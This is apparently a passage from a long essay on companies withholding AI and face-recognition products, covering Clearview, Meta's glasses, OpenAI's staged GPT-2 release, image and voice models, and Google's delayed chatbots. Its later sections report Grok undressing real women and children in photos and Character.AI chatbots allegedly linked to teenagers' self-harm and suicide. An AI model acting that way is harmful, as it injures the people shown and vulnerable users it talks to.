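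### What regulators did to Clearview

On February 5 and 6, 2020, Google, YouTube, Facebook and the payment service Venmo told Clearview to stop copying pictures from their sites, according to iiab.live's *Clearview AI*, a copy of a Wikipedia article. Ton-That answered that the US Constitution's protection of free speech gave him a right to public information. So the companies that had declined to build a public face search engine were hosting much of the material for one, and their demands did not get the pictures back.

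Privacy regulators in Europe, Canada and Australia found that Clearview had broken the law by collecting their citizens' faces without consent, and several imposed fines. By September 2023 Clearview had stopped doing business in Europe but had paid none of the fines, Hill told Hendrix. The regulators have forced the company out of their countries, but their citizens' faces remain in its database. In October 2026 Clearview was still fighting the British regulator, arguing that its technology does not monitor people's behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*).

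The American Civil Liberties Union sued Clearview under the Illinois law. Clearview settled in 2022 and agreed not to give businesses or private individuals access to the database, according to Marketplace's *Facial recognition startup Clearview AI could change privacy as we know it* (2023). The settlement closed the market Clearview had tried first and left the police as its customers.

That market has kept growing. Clearview's customers include the US immigration enforcement agency, according to Cushing and Masnick on the blog Techdirt. The Bureau of Indian Affairs is also a customer and sought six accounts for missing-person cases, according to *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement* (Kimery, 2026). *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition* (Kimery, 2026) describes a prototype the company has built that could follow a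 match with automated research into the person's background and associates.

### Meta's glasses

Facebook considered adding face recognition to its first smart glasses in 2021. Andrew Bosworth, who ran the project and is now Meta's chief technology officer, told employees that February that "the benefits are so clear, and the risks are so clear", according to MacRumors (2021). The company dropped the idea because of technical problems and ethical questions.

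Meta returned to face recognition within five years. In February 2026 the New York Times reported on Name Tag, a planned feature that would let wearers of Meta's Ray-Ban glasses identify people and get information about them from an AI assistant. Meta planned to release it first at a conference for blind people. Biometric Update's *Meta plans launch of facial recognition to smart glasses* (2026) quotes an internal memo that recommended launching in a "dynamic political environment" when civil society groups would be busy with other concerns. The privacy group EPIC (2026) asked federal and state regulators to block the feature, and more than 70 organizations urged Meta to abandon it, according to PetaPixel's *Meta Removes Facial Recognition Code from Ray-Ban Smart Glasses App* (2026).

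On June 4 WIRED reported that face-recognition code for Meta's smart glasses was already in the app that connects them to a phone. Meta had added core parts of the code as early as January but had not switched the feature on, according to *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (Horne, 2026). It could turn faces into biometric signatures and store unrecognized faces on the phone. The code was on 50 million phones, according to *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026). Meta removed it the day after WIRED's report, denied that the timing was related, and did not tell WIRED whether the code would return.

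*Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Bosworth defended the idea in July. He said that blind people's most common request to Meta is to be told who is in the room, and that veterans with brain injuries want help remembering who they are talking to. He said both groups want to recognize people they know and do not need a central database of faces.

This is a good argument for a narrow product. A tool that recognised only the wearer's contacts who had agreed to it would do most of what Bosworth described and be of little use to a stalker. But storing the faces of strangers goes beyond that, even if the data stays on the phone. The memo is also hard to reconcile with Bosworth's 2021 statement that wide access to such technology was "a debate we need to have with the public", quoted in IAPP's *Facebook, Google have unreleased biometrics capabilities*.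 Meta's restraint had depended on its managers' judgement of the risks, and that judgement could change without any new law or public decision.

### Did restraint hand the field to Clearview?

One reading is that large companies with lawyers, security teams and reputations to protect left the market to a company that gave its app to nearly any officer who asked. Google would probably have kept better records of who searched for whom, and its reported opt-in version would have left out people who never agreed to take part.

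But a Google product probably would not have stopped Clearview. An opt-in database would not have contained most of the people police were looking for, so police would still have wanted a database of everyone. A Google search engine that included everyone would have given a stalking tool to far more people than Clearview ever served. Hill thinks someone else would probably have built Clearview's product if Ton-That had not. A release by Google might even have encouraged imitators by ending the taboo that Clearview had to break.

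The restraint also delayed some benefits. The US Department of Homeland Security's first case using Clearview began with images of child abuse from an account in another country. The software led investigators to a man in Las Vegas whose Facebook account contained photographs of the child, Hill said in The Markup's *Face Scanning and the Freedom to "Be Stupid In Public"* (2023). Clearview AI's *Long Island Missing Child Rescue Operation Results in Successful Location* (2026) credits a more recent operation with finding 34 missing children and teenagers. The Long Island account is the company's own publicity, but the Las Vegas case shows a serious drawback of keeping the tool from everyone. Police access under strict rules could have provided the same benefit without a public search engine.

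The other reading is that the restraint protected billions of ordinary users for a decade and gave lawmakers time. The claim about protecting users is largely right. PimEyes is available, but someone has to know about it, get a photograph and upload it. Glasses that name everyone in view would remove those steps, and many more people would use them.

Lawmakers made much less use of the time. Schmidt had partly wanted to avoid new laws, and for years there was no product to alarm the public. About six months before Hill's article, Clearview demonstrated its app to Democratic state attorneys general in a private box at a Rolling Stones concert. Some called it creepy, but none opened an investigation. Hill thinks that people who see such a tool often assume it already exists. In early 2020, her article created momentum for a federal law, but the covid pandemic then drew attention away. Massachusetts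 did pass rules for police searches.

The strongest American protection is still the law Illinois passed in 2008, three years before Schmidt said that Google was withholding face recognition. The law does restrain companies. The owner of Madison Square Garden in New York has used face recognition to turn away lawyers whose firms were suing it, including one who was taking her daughter's Girl Scout troop to a Christmas show. It does not use the technology at its theatre in Chicago, because the Illinois law prevents it.

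## OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, and the image and voice models after it

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI, then a nonprofit research laboratory in San Francisco, announced a language model called GPT-2 but published only a small version of it. According to Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* (2019), no major research group was known to have kept AI work secret for safety reasons before. Google had withheld a possible face recognition product eight years earlier, but GPT-2 was a research result, and AI researchers usually published their models with their papers.

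The full GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights. OpenAI trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from eight million web pages. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reports that it could continue a story for a page or more. It could also translate, summarize and answer questions a little, though OpenAI had not trained it for those tasks. On familiar subjects such as Brexit, about half of its attempts were reasonable. It also repeated itself and sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

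OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or faked posts, and send spam. People already did all of these things, but GPT-2 could make them much cheaper. OpenAI also expected larger models to be better. Jack Clark helped write the announcement and later co-founded Anthropic. In *Import AI 375*, Clark (2024) recalls that when he and his colleagues looked at GPT-2, they also saw "all the successors to it that could be built".

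OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model's weights, the training code and the data. It admitted that some other researchers could reproduce the model, and that it was not sure the decision was right. It hoped to limit how many groups reproduced the model at first, and to give the field time to discuss what to publish.

### Four versions in nine months

The February announcement promised only another public discussion in six months. In May, OpenAI adopted a staged release for the larger versions.

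| Date in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February 14 | 124 million | A paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Samples of text from all four versions, and a simple program for detecting such text |
| August | 774 million | A standard contract for sharing models, and a report on the project |
| November 5 | 1.5 billion | A better detector, and a longer report |

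OpenAI also gave selected partners access to the two largest versions, either under a legal agreement or through a secure interface that returned text but not the weights. Research groups at Cornell, the Middlebury Institute, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin took part. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reported what OpenAI and these partners had learned.

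### What OpenAI and its partners learned

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell tested whether people believed news stories written by GPT-2. In an early experiment, a person picked out the better samples, and 72 percent of one group of readers found them credible, compared with 83 percent for real New York Times articles, as OpenAI reported in August.

Kreps and McCain then removed the human editor and used only a program to screen out obviously faulty text. Readers gave the 355-million version an average credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full version 6.91. Those who noticed a factual mistake often explained it away because the story seemed plausible. OpenAI took the small difference between the two largest versions as a reason to release the full one. By the same reasoning, holding back the full version after August can't have prevented much.

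Text from larger versions of GPT-2 was harder to detect. OpenAI first tried a simple program that looked only at the words and pairs of words in a text. It was right 88 percent of the time for the smallest version and 74 percent for the largest. Random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. By November OpenAI had a detector that was right about 95 percent of the time even for the largest version.

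A detector that accurate can still be nearly useless if machine-written text is rare. Suppose machines wrote 100 of the 10,000 posts on a website. The detector would catch 95 of them, but it would also flag 495 of the 9,900 posts that people wrote, so about five out of six accusations would be false. OpenAI estimated that a detector in real use would probably need to be right 99.9 to 99.99 percent of the time.

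The Middlebury group, which studies terrorism, fine-tuned four copies of GPT-2, one each on writings by white supremacists, Marxists, jihadist Islamists and anarchists, and compared the vocabulary and topics of their output. Each copy quickly learned to produce consistent propaganda for its ideology. An existing detector missed most of this text but almost never flagged human writing. The researchers thought such a detector could still be of some use, because if it flags even one or two percent of an account's posts, a language model is probably writing some of them.

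OpenAI's staff also watched public forums where people organize disinformation and harassment. They found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but very few explicit plans and no sign that anyone was writing the code. Most of those people seemed to know little about the technology, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attribute the discussion to press coverage of the February announcement, so the warning had drawn the attention of some of the people OpenAI was worried about.

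All this is weak evidence about whether the full model was safe, because OpenAI had not yet published it and the staff could not see what skilled criminals or intelligence agencies were doing. They did know that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. Clark's 2024 account is better evidence. He writes that everything on OpenAI's list did happen, but mostly with much better systems that came out far later. He thinks the most disruptive use was probably mass-producing low-grade text to make money, which OpenAI had not foreseen.

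### Grover, and the argument that the forger makes the best detective

The first well-documented model of the same size as GPT-2 appeared in May 2019, about three and a half months after OpenAI announced GPT-2. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) described Grover, a 1.5-billion-parameter model with the same design as GPT-2 that wrote news articles. Given a headline such as "Link Found Between Vaccines and Autism", it wrote the article and could make up an author. Training took two weeks and cost $25,000, and collecting its training articles cost another $10,000. When Grover rewrote propaganda, readers' average rating of its trustworthiness rose from 2.19 to 2.42 out of 3.

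Zellers and colleagues built Grover to study defences, and they concluded that researchers should release such models. Grover could tell its own articles from human ones with 92 percent accuracy, while the best other detectors managed 73 percent. Their explanation involves the way these programs choose words. To avoid nonsense, the program restricts the model at each step to its likelier words, for example those that together make up 96 percent of the probability. People sometimes use one of the unlikely words. If the model's probabilities are accurate, the chance that a human text of n words never does so is

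0.96ⁿ

The chance that a human-written article of 500 words contains no unlikely words is about one in 700 million, so an article without any is suspicious. But a detector can detect this only if its estimates of which words are unlikely closely match the generator's, which makes the generator itself the best suited to the task.

The case for releasing the full model as a defence was reasonable, but OpenAI's own results suggest it was weaker than Zellers and colleagues made it sound. OpenAI's best detector used RoBERTa, a model designed to analyse text instead of writing it, and it did better than a detector built on a version of GPT-2 of the same size. If this holds generally, defenders need plenty of a model's output but not the model itself, and OpenAI had published a large set of GPT-2's output in May. The weights are still useful for studying altered copies, which can be harder to detect.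 When OpenAI's researchers retrained GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, the accuracy of one detector fell from about 84 percent to 76.

Grover's developers argued for releasing text generators like it, but they gave the largest version to other researchers first, as OpenAI was doing with GPT-2.

### A student who changed his mind

In early June Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had copied the full GPT-2. Leahy (2019) estimated in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he had spent 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money. Computing was the expensive part, and Google had lent him a week on a cluster of its specialized chips through a free programme for researchers. He planned to publish the weights on July 1 unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to.

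OpenAI contacted Leahy almost immediately. Clark and two of GPT-2's developers spent an hour on a call with him, but he still meant to publish his model. Buck Shlegeris, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, then persuaded him to keep it private. Shlegeris's argument, which had little to do with GPT-2, was that somebody would someday build a truly dangerous model, and researchers ought to be in the habit of respecting one another's safety concerns before that happened.

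By then Leahy had also learned that his copy of GPT-2 didn't work well. His *Addendum* compares the two models by perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between when it predicts the next one. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, GPT-2 scored 8.6 and his copy scored 109.5. He doubted that his copy was even as dangerous as the smallest version OpenAI had published. The episode is limited evidence for the strength of the new norm, because a faulty model is easy to give up. But Leahy stopped working on the model even though he thought he knew how to repair it.

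He soon changed his position, and in 2020 he helped found EleutherAI, a volunteer group that set out to build an open equivalent of GPT-3, OpenAI's next model.

### OpenGPT-2

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, published a full-size copy of GPT-2 in August 2019, six months after OpenAI's announcement and shortly after its release of the 774-million-parameter version. *OpenGPT-2* put the value of the computing, which Google had again supplied for free, at about $50,000. Neither student had worked on language models before. They adapted the Grover team's published code, and their model performed about as well as GPT-2 on most of the tests they ran.

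They said they published because many others could do the same, so the delay protected nobody, and because models of this kind were the best available tool for detecting machine-written text. Joliot had used a version of the first reason in 1939, when he decided that other laboratories would publish their neutron results whatever he did.

OpenAI and the groups replicating GPT-2 seem to have had trouble reaching each other. Gokaslan and colleagues tried several times to contact GPT-2's developers with technical questions, without success. Solaiman and colleagues complained that they could seldom find out how other groups' replications were going. OpenAI did speak to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, most of which never published.

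Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, had predicted much of this the day after the announcement. He estimated in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) that copying the model would cost $50,000 to $100,000 and take at least a couple of months. He also pointed out that the hard part of a new technology is usually showing that it can be done. OpenAI had shown in February that such a model could be built, as Fouchier had shown for contagious bird flu in his Malta talk.

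Researchers could request a similar model, Grover, about three and a half months after OpenAI announced GPT-2, and everyone else could get one after about six. OpenAI withheld its own model for two and a half months after the Brown students published theirs. By November other groups had released larger models, and OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule to provide a test case of a complete staged release.

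### The critics and the replies

Many researchers thought OpenAI was seeking publicity. According to VentureBeat, critics including François Chollet, who created a widely used AI programming library, called the decision fear-mongering. OpenAI had let journalists try the full model, which added to the criticism. One researcher complained on Twitter, in a post quoted by The Next Web, that he knew of no colleague who had seen it.

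Other critics worried that secrecy would harm open research. Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine learning research at Nvidia, argued that it would hurt students and poorly funded academics but do little to stop malicious groups, who could rebuild the model from the paper. Howard added that foreign governments were the most likely to spend $100,000 on disinformation, and that withholding the model would leave everyone else less able to defend themselves.

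In *OpenAI*, an essay in The Gradient, the researcher Hugh Zhang argued that secrecy was the wrong response to the danger. He reasoned that a technology that deceives people loses much of its power once they know about it, as had happened with Photoshop, whereas knowing about nuclear weapons protects nobody from fallout. Zhang also doubted that GPT-2 was good enough to fool anyone for long. In OpenAI's featured sample, a story about English-speaking unicorns, the animals have a single horn in one sentence and four in the next. He suggested that OpenAI commit to a release date if it wanted a short delay.

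Zhang was right about GPT-2, though his comparison with Photoshop has held up less well. Scepticism helps against a single fake article, but it doesn't stop spam from crowding out other writing, and too much of it may lead people to disbelieve true reports.

OpenAI's defenders mostly conceded that GPT-2 itself might be harmless. In its announcement, OpenAI had called the decision an experiment, reasoning that AI researchers would eventually need rules about what to publish and should start practising. Two of its researchers, Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage, said they were not highly confident that the good uses would outnumber the bad. Axios reported that Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, told two AI researchers from Facebook that the people who designed Twitter and Facebook had not considered what those platforms might do to democracy. Howard wrote at first that he did not know if OpenAI should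 release the model, but within a week he told Axios that OpenAI had done the right thing and explained itself badly.

Some others followed OpenAI's example. Besides the Grover team, the software company Hugging Face held back one of its large models, and the Israeli company AI21 Labs released only a version comparable to the GPT-2 models already available. Salesforce published its large model but added an analysis of its possible effects on society. These were small steps, and most of the companies had little to lose by taking them. Still, hardly any AI laboratory had published an assessment of how people might misuse its models before 2019, and such assessments have since become common.

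In 2024, Clark thought OpenAI had named the right dangers but had not run enough experiments to show that they were close. He also suspected that withholding the model had led more people to replicate it, to prove OpenAI wrong. That motive is plausible for Leahy and the Brown students. But publishing everything in February would have removed the need for copies only by giving everyone the model six months sooner.

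His most persuasive objection concerns cost. Clark estimated that training GPT-2 cost at most $100,000 in 2019 and at most $500 five years later. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, put the later cost at about $20, though that figure probably fits the smallest version better than the full one. Even a worldwide ban on publishing GPT-2 would have delayed access to a similar model by only a few years. Open models have since become far more capable. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2025, has about a trillion parameters, more than 600 times as many as GPT-2, and can write working software.

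### What it cost OpenAI, and what came of it

OpenAI lost some goodwill among academics, who joked about its name. It kept scientific credit because it had published the GPT-2 paper, and it had no product to delay. Its staff spent a good deal of time monitoring and negotiating contracts with partners, which was probably the largest direct expense.

Holding back GPT-2 does not seem to have deterred investors. OpenAI created a for-profit company in March 2019, and in July Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in it. It is impossible to tell whether the attention GPT-2 attracted helped secure the investment. The size of the investment does show that the restraint did OpenAI almost no competitive harm, and it is one reason the accusation of hype has persisted.

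OpenAI described its next model, GPT-3, in May 2020. It had 175 billion parameters, and its weights, unlike GPT-2's, were never published. In June OpenAI began to offer access through a programming interface, first to people it had approved from a waiting list. OpenAI said that it could cut off customers who misused the model and that the income would pay for more research. It had earlier built a secure interface for its GPT-2 partners, which was a smaller version of this arrangement.

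Solaiman and colleagues had warned in 2019 that the real danger might come when someone built an easy public interface for producing text in bulk, because unskilled people could then misuse it. Far more people can use an interface than a file of weights that only engineers know how to run. OpenAI then built such an interface itself and tried to police its use. Clark later found that annoying and disruptive uses of language models had grown along with simple products such as ChatGPT, which supports the warning.

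OpenAI's motives also became harder to judge from GPT-3 onwards, because keeping the weights private was now both the safer choice and the one that brought in money. Withholding GPT-2's weights had earned the laboratory nothing directly.

### DALL-E 2, Imagen and Stable Diffusion

OpenAI took a similar approach with DALL-E 2, announced on April 6, 2022, which made realistic images from written descriptions. OpenAI removed violent and sexual images from the training data and admitted only a small number of users, who could not share realistic faces at first. In May, Google described a rival model, Imagen, but released neither the code nor a public demonstration. Google was concerned about misuse and about the prejudices and pornography in the huge collections of web images used to train such models.

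On August 22 the London company Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, which anyone could run on a good home computer. The company's founder said it cost about $600,000 to train. It came out four and a half months after DALL-E 2 and three months after Imagen. Researchers in Munich had published the underlying method in December 2021, so Stable Diffusion was not simply an imitation of either. The model came with a filter against sexual images, but users could switch it off by editing the code.

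OpenAI dropped its waiting list on September 28, five weeks later. Competition may not have been the only reason, because OpenAI had already been admitting people much faster since July and said it had improved its safeguards. Google let the public try Imagen in a very limited form that November and did not offer it widely until 2023. Both companies had kept their models from ordinary users for several months, and neither had much influence over what happened once an unrestricted model was available.

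Clark notes that abuse of synthetic images increased once simple tools such as Stable Diffusion appeared. The worst abuse involved children. In the autumn of 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, found more than 20,000 AI-generated images posted to a single dark-web forum in one month, and judged nearly 3,000 of them criminal. Many people who made such images used open models on their own machines, where no company could see what they were doing.

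Image generation has since become an ordinary feature of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, and open models better than Stable Diffusion are free to download. Misuse no longer depends on open weights. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, after users had it undress real women and children in photographs. In the United States, the Take It Down Act has required websites since May 2026 to remove intimate images, real or fake, within 48 hours if the person shown did not consent. Congress passed the law in 2025, more than two and a half years after Stable Diffusion was released, so the few months in 2022 when only cautious companies had good image models were far too short for legislators to act.

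### Voice Engine and its rivals

On March 29, 2024, OpenAI announced Voice Engine, which could imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording. The company let a handful of partners use it, for example to give a voice back to patients who had lost theirs, and said it had not decided whether to release it more widely. It was an election year in the United States, and OpenAI specifically mentioned the risk of imitated voices during an election.

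By then voice cloning had been on sale for more than a year. The start-up ElevenLabs had opened its service to the public in January 2023. Within weeks people were using it to imitate celebrities reading out hateful messages, and the company limited cloning to paying customers. In January 2024 thousands of voters in New Hampshire received phone calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the primary. A political consultant had arranged the calls, and a magician had used ElevenLabs to make the recording for him.

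OpenAI said it first developed Voice Engine in late 2022, so competitors matched it within a few months at most, before the public heard that OpenAI was holding anything back. The case resembles Amazon's and Microsoft's 2020 promises not to sell face recognition to American police, who already had other suppliers. Holding back Voice Engine kept it from OpenAI's customers, who far outnumbered ElevenLabs's, and protected OpenAI from blame for the next fake phone call, but anyone who looked for voice cloning could still get it elsewhere.

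Like OpenAI, Microsoft held back a voice model, VALL-E 2, in mid-2024, Clark reported in *Import AI 377*. The model needed only three seconds of speech to imitate a voice, and Microsoft's researchers considered it the first system of its kind to match human speech.

Holding back hurt OpenAI's competitive position more than it had with GPT-2, because this time a market existed. Investors valued ElevenLabs at $11 billion in February 2026. OpenAI gave up only part of that business, since it used the same technology for the ready-made voices in ChatGPT and sold those voices to other companies.

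Safeguards vary widely among sellers. Consumer Reports, an American consumer group, examined six voice-cloning products in 2025 and found that four did little to check that the speaker had agreed to the cloning. Criminals now use cloned voices to pose as relatives in trouble or as company executives. Nobody has a reliable count of these frauds, partly because few victims record the call.

In its 2024 announcement, OpenAI had also asked for specific preparations, including that banks stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity. In July 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said at a Federal Reserve conference that he was terrified that some banks still did this.

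## Chatbots withheld before ChatGPT: Google and Anthropic

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free online chatbot based on a language model, to the public on November 30, 2022. It had a million users within five days. Google and Anthropic already had chatbots they could have released. Google had described its first in January 2020, and Anthropic, a start-up founded in 2021 by former OpenAI staff, had finished one in the summer of 2022. Both companies had decided against a public launch but reversed that decision within four months of ChatGPT's release.

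### Meena and LaMDA

Google's chatbot, Meena, started as a side project of the engineer Daniel De Freitas. It had 2.6 billion parameters, somewhat more than GPT-2, and Google trained it mostly on public conversations from social media. To judge it, the researchers asked people two questions about each of its replies. Did the reply make sense? Was it specific to the conversation? "That's nice" makes sense after "I love tennis", but it would fit almost any remark. The score was the average of the two percentages:

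score = (share that made sense + share that were specific) / 2

Humans scored 86 percent, Meena 79 percent, and the best other chatbots 56 percent. Neither question was about whether the replies were true.

Google published the research but did not release the model. It said that safety and bias problems ruled out a public demonstration for the moment. It also said that it might share the model with researchers in the coming months, but it never did.

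In April 2020 Facebook published its own chatbot, BlenderBot, along with the weights. In Facebook's tests, three quarters of the judges preferred BlenderBot to Meena for a long conversation. By that narrow measure, Facebook had matched Meena within three months. But BlenderBot was a download for engineers, and few people outside research noticed it.

De Freitas's main ally at Google was Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all language models since. Google had published that paper in full, so its competitors already had the most valuable idea, and Google was now withholding only a product built on it. Shazeer predicted in an internal memo, "Meena Eats the World", that language models would become part of everyday life.

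Shazeer and De Freitas reportedly asked Google to let outside researchers try the chatbot, to add it to Google Assistant and to show it to the public. Executives refused, at least once because the program didn't meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. Both men left in 2021 to found Character.AI, although Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had asked Shazeer to stay.

By then Google had developed Meena into a larger system, LaMDA. Pichai presented it in May 2021 with a recorded conversation in which it played the dwarf planet Pluto. The largest version had 137 billion parameters. It generated several candidate replies, discarded any that scored badly for safety, and chose the best of the rest. It could also look up facts with a search tool and revise its draft, but in Google's own tests roughly a quarter of the replies that made factual claims had no support in a reliable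 source. The researchers also warned that people might confide in such a program even when they knew it wasn't human.

In August 2022, Google let people try LaMDA in an app called AI Test Kitchen, but only through a set of structured scenarios, according to Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots*. Only employees could have open-ended conversations with it. Blake Lemoine, an engineer who had that access, told the Washington Post in June 2022 that LaMDA was sentient, and Google fired him in July. The episode probably made Google's managers more reluctant to launch the chatbot.

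### What Google was afraid of

In December 2022, soon after ChatGPT's launch, employees asked at a company-wide meeting whether Google was losing its advantage to less cautious rivals. Pichai and Jeff Dean, who led AI research, answered that Google had more to lose than a start-up, citing "reputational risk". People rely on Google's search engine for correct answers, and they might trust it less if LaMDA produced hateful or false statements under the same name. Dean complained that some competitors' models "make stuff up" when they are unsure. He also said that Google had so far kept language models "under the covers" in its products and wanted to use them more prominently. So Google was already benefiting from the technology in its own business, but had not let the public talk to it.

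Google also had commercial reasons to hold back. It earns money when people click on advertisements next to search results, and nobody had a good way to fit those into a conversation. TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot* quotes Aaron Levie, head of the software company Box, who thought Google did not really want to answer every question directly because people would then click around the web less. Chatbot answers were also expensive. In early 2023, John Hennessy, chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, estimated that one cost about ten times as much as an ordinary search.

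A chatbot's invented facts could hurt the public or Google itself, so concern for either was a reason not to launch. Google's handling of outside researchers is one clue to which concern mattered more. A company that mainly wanted to understand the danger would have given them access, as OpenAI did with the larger versions of GPT-2, but Google reportedly turned down a request for it. Gaurav Nemade, the first product manager for LaMDA, told TheWrap that Google "thinks a lot about how something can damage its reputation".

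The timing of Google's reversal also fits this explanation. Google launched a chatbot within four months of ChatGPT, without having solved the problem of invented facts, because competition had made it riskier to wait. Some of the people who turned down Shazeer and De Freitas were probably sincere about safety. But the company seems to have listened to them mainly because their advice suited its commercial interest, and it overruled them once that interest changed.

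The same article in TheWrap contained two predictions. One was that ChatGPT would take the criticism that would otherwise have landed on Google, and that its mistakes would teach people to be sceptical of chatbots, so a cautious company could follow safely. The other came from Lemoine, who said that if ChatGPT became a real threat, Google would "just bite the bullet and release LaMDA", which would easily beat it. Google did release a version of LaMDA, but the other predictions were badly wrong at first.

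### The emergency of 2022 and 2023

Google's management declared a "code red" in December 2022. Pichai moved teams from other projects to AI products. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had stepped back from daily work three years earlier but came in to review the plans.

On February 6, 2023, Google announced Bard, a chatbot based on a smaller version of LaMDA. In an advertisement, Bard produced the false statement that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Another telescope had done that in 2004. Reuters reported the mistake on February 8, and Alphabet's shares fell nearly 8 percent that day, reducing the company's market value by about $100 billion.

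That figure is a poor measure of what Google's mistake, or its caution, cost the company, though it is often cited as one. The shares returned to roughly their earlier price about two months later. Microsoft, which had built OpenAI's technology into its search engine Bing, made similar errors in its own presentation that week, including several wrong figures from a company's financial report. When a blogger pointed them out, Microsoft's share price hardly moved. Investors seem to have punished Google for appearing to fall behind, and they would probably have forgiven the error in a company that seemed to be leading.

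Google opened Bard to people in the United States and Britain, with a waiting list, on March 21, 2023, more than three years after it had described Meena. In April the company merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, and set them to work on Gemini. That model replaced LaMDA's successors, and Google later renamed Bard after it.

In August 2024 Google agreed to pay Character.AI about $2.7 billion in a deal that licensed the start-up's technology and brought back Shazeer, De Freitas and some of their colleagues. Shazeer became one of the technical leaders of Gemini. The payment is the best available estimate of what Google lost by refusing to release Meena. It may be too high, because part of the money paid for the licence and bought out Character.AI's investors, and Shazeer might have left even if Google had put Meena into its Assistant. But it leaves out the three years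 he spent building something else, so it could also be too low.

### How much lasting harm Google suffered

Google later suffered the embarrassments that Pichai and Dean had feared. In February 2024, Gemini's image generator drew German soldiers of the Second World War as Black and Asian people, and Google stopped it from making pictures of people for several months. That May, the AI summaries above Google's search results advised someone to add glue to pizza sauce. Both incidents were in the news for weeks.

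Neither visibly damaged the business Google had been protecting. Its search revenue rose from $162 billion in 2022 to about $225 billion in 2025, which suggests that the executives overestimated the reputational risk. They had reason to be cautious in 2022, though, because nobody yet knew how the public would react to a chatbot that was often wrong. ChatGPT may have made people more tolerant of such errors, as TheWrap guessed it would, but more slowly than TheWrap expected.

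The recovery in chatbots took longer. At the end of 2025 Google reported that more than 750 million people used the Gemini app each month. That December, after Google released Gemini 3, OpenAI's Sam Altman declared a code red, three years after Google's. Google's current model, Gemini 4, is among the strongest available to the public.

Few companies had Google's resources for catching up. It could pay for years of work out of its search profits, it designed its own AI chips, and it could put Gemini in front of the billions of people who already used Android phones and its search engine. Around the time of its own emergency, Google also bought a share in its rival Anthropic for about $300 million, and it invested considerably more later.

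### Character.AI and the harm Google had warned about

Character.AI opened its chatbot to the public in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT and two years and eight months after Google described Meena. Character.AI's two founders, who had asked Google to give the public a chatbot like Meena, were therefore the first to do so.

The service let people invent a character, or choose a film hero or a historical figure, and talk to it for as long as they liked. Investors valued the company at $1 billion in March 2023. Many users were teenagers.

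In October 2024 Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued the company. Her 14-year-old son had died by suicide after months of conversations with one of its characters. More families later sued, claiming that their children had harmed themselves or died by suicide after using the platform, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Several suits also named Google, because of its deal with the company and the founders' earlier work at Google. In November 2025 Character.AI stopped people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters, and in January 2026 it and Google agreed to settle several of the cases.

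Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. In court it blamed high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Two days later a large group of state attorneys general told the court that any sale would have to address child safety and privacy. They alleged that the company had marketed its product as harmless entertainment while knowing that the chatbots "posed serious safety risks", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). In early December the company announced that a buyer had bid just over $32 million for its platform at auction. The bid, which still needed the court's approval, was little more than 1 percent of what Google had paid two years earlier.

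The bankruptcy is only mixed evidence that Google was right to refuse in 2020 and 2021. Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, points out that the company also had trouble earning enough money. It had lost its founders to Google, and serving more than 20 million people a month was expensive when most of them paid nothing. The lawsuits would have been a burden in any case, but a profitable company might have survived them.

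The claims about the deaths are also hard to judge, despite the number of lawsuits. In the settled cases, no court decided whether the chatbot caused the death. Among so many users, some would have died by suicide even if they had never used the service. The cases are still good evidence that some vulnerable teenagers spent a lot of time with the characters and that the company's safeguards for them were weak. Otherwise the company would have had less reason to shut minors out of its main product.

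Pichai and Dean discussed false and offensive answers with their staff, whereas the harm alleged against Character.AI came from people growing attached to a program that was very good at playing a part. The LaMDA researchers had come closer to this danger when they warned that people might confide in the model. So Google's safety reviewers had better grounds for caution than its executives gave in public, at least for an open-ended companion that children could use. The grounds for withholding a plain question-and-answer assistant were weaker, though families have since sued OpenAI too over deaths that followed long conversations with ChatGPT.

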